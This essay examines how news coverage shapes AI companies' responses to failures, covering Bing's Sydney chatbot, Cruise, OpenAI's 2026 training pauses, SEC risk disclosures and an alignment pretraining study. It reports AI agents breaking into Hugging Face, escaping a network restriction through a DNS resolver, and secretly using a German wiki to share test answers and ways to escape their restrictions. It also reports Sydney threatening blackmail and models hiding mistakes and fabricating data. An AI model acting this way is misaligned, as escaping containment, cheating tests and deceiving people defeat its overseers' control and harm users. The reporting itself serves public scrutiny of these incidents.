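A company can respond to a news story much faster than a legislature can. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, and OpenAI stopped some of its training soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Neither response proves that coverage mattered. Companies often learn of a failure from their own logs or customers around the time they hear from reporters, and few would admit to acting because of bad headlines.

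In the best-documented recent case, reporters and outside researchers seem to have had more influence on what OpenAI disclosed than on whether it changed its systems.

### What each account encourages a company to do

Suppose the company that sold the dental practice its agent wakes up on Wednesday to one of the three leads.

If a story's lead blames the agent, the company can promise a better one, and few readers will ask why the old one could delete files without confirmation. Critics say that AI companies also benefit from such stories, which make the product look powerful. Looking powerful does little to sell dentists an agent that wipes records, but it may greatly help a company that raises money by promising ever more capable AI.

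If reporters blame the manager in the lead, the company can add a warning to the manual and forbid vague instructions in its terms of use. These changes cost almost nothing and leave the dangerous setting in place.

If a reporter blames the company in the lead, it may lose customers, face a lawsuit and see its share price fall. It could then add the confirmation step or tell its staff to stop talking to reporters.

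Companies have changed both what they do and what they disclose after news coverage. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a widely covered audit showing that facial analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, all three companies had cut their error rates for this group, by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misjudged the gender of about 31 and 23 percent of these women. This is good evidence that naming a company can get it to improve its product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the press, because the researchers had also sent the companies their results.

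Cruise, a robotaxi company, left out part of what happened when it responded to news coverage of a crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the company's leaders had fixated on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the collision. They told reporters about the other driver but not about the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the accident.

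### Microsoft after "Sydney"

Microsoft added a chat mode to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name. Within days it was threatening people. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar "I can blackmail you", a message that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses to illustrate misalignment. It told an editor at *The Verge* that it had murdered one of its developers. In a two-hour conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it said it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife.

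The best-known headlines presented the chatbot as the actor. *The Verge* called it "an emotionally manipulative liar", and the *Times* put "I want to be alive" above the transcript of Roose's conversation.

Roose's column appeared on February 16. The next day Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and its answer) and each user to 50 turns a day. It also made the chatbot end a conversation if someone asked about its feelings. Microsoft's announcement said that very long conversations could confuse the model and that, according to its data, most people found their answer within five turns. The company didn't cite the articles or any harm to users.

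The timing suggests that coverage mattered anyway. A user complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022, after a test version wrote "You are irrelevant and doomed", but Microsoft still released a chatbot that behaved in much the same way. Microsoft had, however, identified long sessions as a problem by February 15, before Roose's column appeared, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose before publication that the company might try limiting them. The column probably hurried a change that Microsoft was already considering. Other stories had been appearing for a week, so the press as a whole may have had more influence than the column alone.

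The limits mainly addressed the behaviour that had made headlines and did less about ordinary errors, such as the chatbot's insistence to one user that it was still 2022. Many customers complained that the limits had made the chatbot useless, and Microsoft gradually raised the limit to 30 turns.

In February 2024 the chatbot, by then called Copilot, threatened people again. This time Microsoft blamed users, saying they had deliberately written prompts to bypass its safety filters. It said it had strengthened the filters to block such prompts, a fix that roughly matches its explanation of the cause.

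### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI explained several of its responses to the 2026 incidents in writing, so its stated reasons are easier to check.

| OpenAI's response | Reason it gave | What outsiders had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Late July: two-week pause in some training | The Hugging Face break-in and evidence about Astra, a coming model | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an AI agent |
| September 5: promise of rules for disclosing misalignment | Misalignment had begun to affect the outside world | Researchers and Reuters had revealed a takeover of a German wiki |
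| September 25: second pause | A gap in its network controls | Stories about government websites and leaked images |
| October 23: no internet access for frontier models in training | A need for new safety measures | A series of incidents since July |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the first pause. One was the break-in, and the other was early evidence that Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that those rules required the company to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards. Both reasons concern what OpenAI's models had done or could do, and OpenAI's post mentions no news coverage.

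OpenAI was less consistent with reporters. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told them its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards "in response to this incident" and to Astra's capabilities. The company may have preferred the first explanation because it makes the changes look planned. OpenAI also presented the pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", a phrase that echoed a public letter from safety experts. Public debate may therefore have influenced how the company described the pause more than the decision to pause.

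The order of events supports OpenAI's stated reasons. Its own security alert led it to begin stopping the tests on July 19, two days before the public learned that its models were responsible. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If it had cared only about appearances, it could have chosen a response that used less.

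News organisations explained the second pause differently. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, traces it to an escape on September 20. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Condon (2026), in the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the pause with disclosures made the same day about federal websites, and mentions pressure from lawmakers and technology experts.

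Kahn's explanation has better support, because OpenAI wrote that it would not resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. But the escape happened on a Sunday and OpenAI disclosed the pause on Friday, after a week of damaging stories, so pressure may have affected when it announced the pause.

The escape also showed that the first fixes had been inadequate. In August, OpenAI had described stricter controls to keep risky work off the internet. In October, it ended internet access for its most advanced models during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

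OpenAI made these changes even though reporters often used the word "rogue" that summer, which Higgins thinks excuses the company. But reporters also covered the warnings its staff had missed, so OpenAI faced both accounts that treated the machine as the actor and accounts that blamed the company. We therefore can't tell from this episode what OpenAI would have done if every story had blamed only the agents.

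### The takeover that OpenAI did not announce

Outside scrutiny had a clearer effect on disclosure. On May 24, 2026, OpenAI's agents began writing to DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German site for software developers. They posted about 17,000 messages, exchanging answers to their tests and ways to escape their restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator noticed in June and started deleting the pages. On June 21, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki, and the agents stopped editing it the next day.

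OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the takeover for almost eleven weeks. On Friday, September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published an account reconstructed from the wiki's edit history. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported their findings the same day, along with information from two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed the episode on Saturday and promised a disclosure framework within weeks.

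The company said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be covered in research publications, whereas the Hugging Face break-in was a security incident. This distinction is plausible, since the wiki takeover did far less damage. But OpenAI, which announced its part in the break-in a day after discovering it, may have been quick because a victim had already gone public. It may have been slow to disclose the takeover because almost nobody had noticed. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders kept the takeover hidden while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. (TechRadar places the takeover after the break-in, but it came first.) If Reuters is right, fear of more bad coverage was one reason for the silence.

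No clear rule required OpenAI to speak publicly about the wiki incident. The European code of practice the company had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI's silence then led to bad coverage. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune*, in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, that the admission had renewed questions about the company's transparency. The headline included the claim that OpenAI "stayed quiet about it for weeks".

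OpenAI published its rules on September 16, along with six reports of misbehaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and staff who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). More complex cases, such as those involving other companies, take longer. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin it was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. That is true, but the company had promised the rules the day after Reuters exposed the takeover, so the press probably deserves some credit.

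The rules appear to have made some difference. OpenAI reported the September 20 escape five days later. But it has no obvious way to show that it reports every such case. Transluce, an outside research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and Kahn writes that OpenAI did not reply to questions about it.

### Do alarming headlines punish openness?

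AI companies publish much of the misbehaviour they find in their own tests, and the findings can become alarming headlines. Anthropic's blackmail tests are the best-known example. A company that tests less gets fewer such headlines, which gives executives a reason to limit testing.

Some evidence supports this worry. In May 2025 Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, posted that Claude Opus 4 might contact the press or regulators if it thought a user was doing something seriously immoral. He deleted the post after an outcry, saying that people were taking it out of context. Rivals can also benefit when a company is open about its problems. The day after OpenAI explained its first pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause. Yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules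 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found its models had also breached real systems during tests.

That finding also counts against the worry that coverage discourages disclosure, because Anthropic announced it after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's openness may have encouraged Anthropic's. The blackmail headlines also didn't stop Anthropic from publishing its larger study. Bowman deleted a post, but the finding stayed in the system card. But nobody outside the companies can count the findings they kept to themselves, so these examples are weak evidence of how much coverage discourages disclosure overall.

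The opposite complaint is that companies want the alarm. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) argues that talk of doomsday helps technology companies overstate what their software can do and distances executives from their bad choices. The complaint dates back to at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The decision attracted a lot of coverage, and critics called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

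Some of the company's statements in 2026 could also serve as advertising. Forlini quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, telling reporters that new models would "do quite unprecedented things in the real world". He was explaining the need for caution, but the same claim might attract investors.

The charge fits some disclosures much better than others. A company may gain when people hear that its model is dangerously good at hacking, but it has little to gain from news that its staff missed the warnings. OpenAI kept quiet about thousands of messages on a German wiki, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought stories of runaway agents were good publicity. The September reports are also poor advertisements, since they are more likely to make customers double-check the product's work than admire its power. In one, a model made up earnings data it couldn't find. Other models hid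 mistakes or invented missing historical figures.

Bode also exaggerated in writing on September 24 that nobody was slowing down. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, and it announced another pause the next day. But the company kept working on its products throughout the first pause.

### What companies tell investors

These cases involve two famous companies, so they may not be typical. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared many more AI failures with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Listed companies must describe their material risks in these filings, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements.

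The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model sorted the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into 24 types of risk. Its labels closely matched those of a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For the 1,901 incidents where a company had filed reports both before and after, the researchers checked whether the earlier filings and the company's next one mentioned the incident's type of risk.

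The type of risk appeared neither before nor afterwards for half of the incidents (950). It appeared both before and afterwards for 44.5 percent, only afterwards for 5.2 percent, and only before for the remaining seven.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, but Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after the incident.

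This pattern was widespread. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but in only 2 percent of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a type of harm when it could cost them money. People whom an AI system injures or discriminates against can sue or complain, but hardly anyone can sue over damage to public debate.

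The study offers some indirect evidence about the effect of news coverage. The databases rely on media reports, so most of the 1,901 incidents had probably been in the news. Yet only 23 led a company to revise its filing to mention the specific product or harm, and companies themselves reported only 33. News coverage alone is evidently not enough to make a company tell investors about a failure. The study doesn't compare heavily covered incidents with obscure ones, though, so a major scandal might still have an effect.

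Company filings mentioned more AI risks over time. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in them fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But many types of risk entered the filings together after ChatGPT's release, which suggests a general change in how companies wrote about AI rather than a response to particular failures. Incidents are also matched to filings only by type of risk, so one vague sentence about inaccurate chatbots can cover hundreds of incidents.

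OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the comparison because they weren't registered with the SEC in the period it covers. This is a serious gap, since OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Some companies in the study changed their products after an incident. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from "regulators, courts or the press", without separating the three. Legal pressure played a large part in at least two cases. California had suspended Cruise's permits, and a court had approved a $650 million privacy settlement eight months before Meta acted.

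### Stories about AI as training data

News stories could also affect AI systems directly, because developers train language models on text from the internet. The coverage of Sydney may already have done so. In August 2024 a Twitter user showed that Meta's Llama 3.1, a model unrelated to Bing, could imitate Sydney on request and produce a rant about Kevin Roose, presumably because it had been trained on articles and posts about the chatbot. But this example doesn't show that such coverage makes models misbehave unprompted.

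In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the broader idea by training several language models from scratch and varying how much of the text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They then gave the models scenarios in which they had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more likely to choose the misaligned action, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. The later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

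The added documents were synthetic, and the experiment concerned writing about AI in general, including science fiction, research papers and forum posts as well as news, so it doesn't show how much journalism contributes. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones. The result is a poor reason for reporters to avoid stories about AI failures, since developers choose their training text and can add examples of good behaviour themselves.
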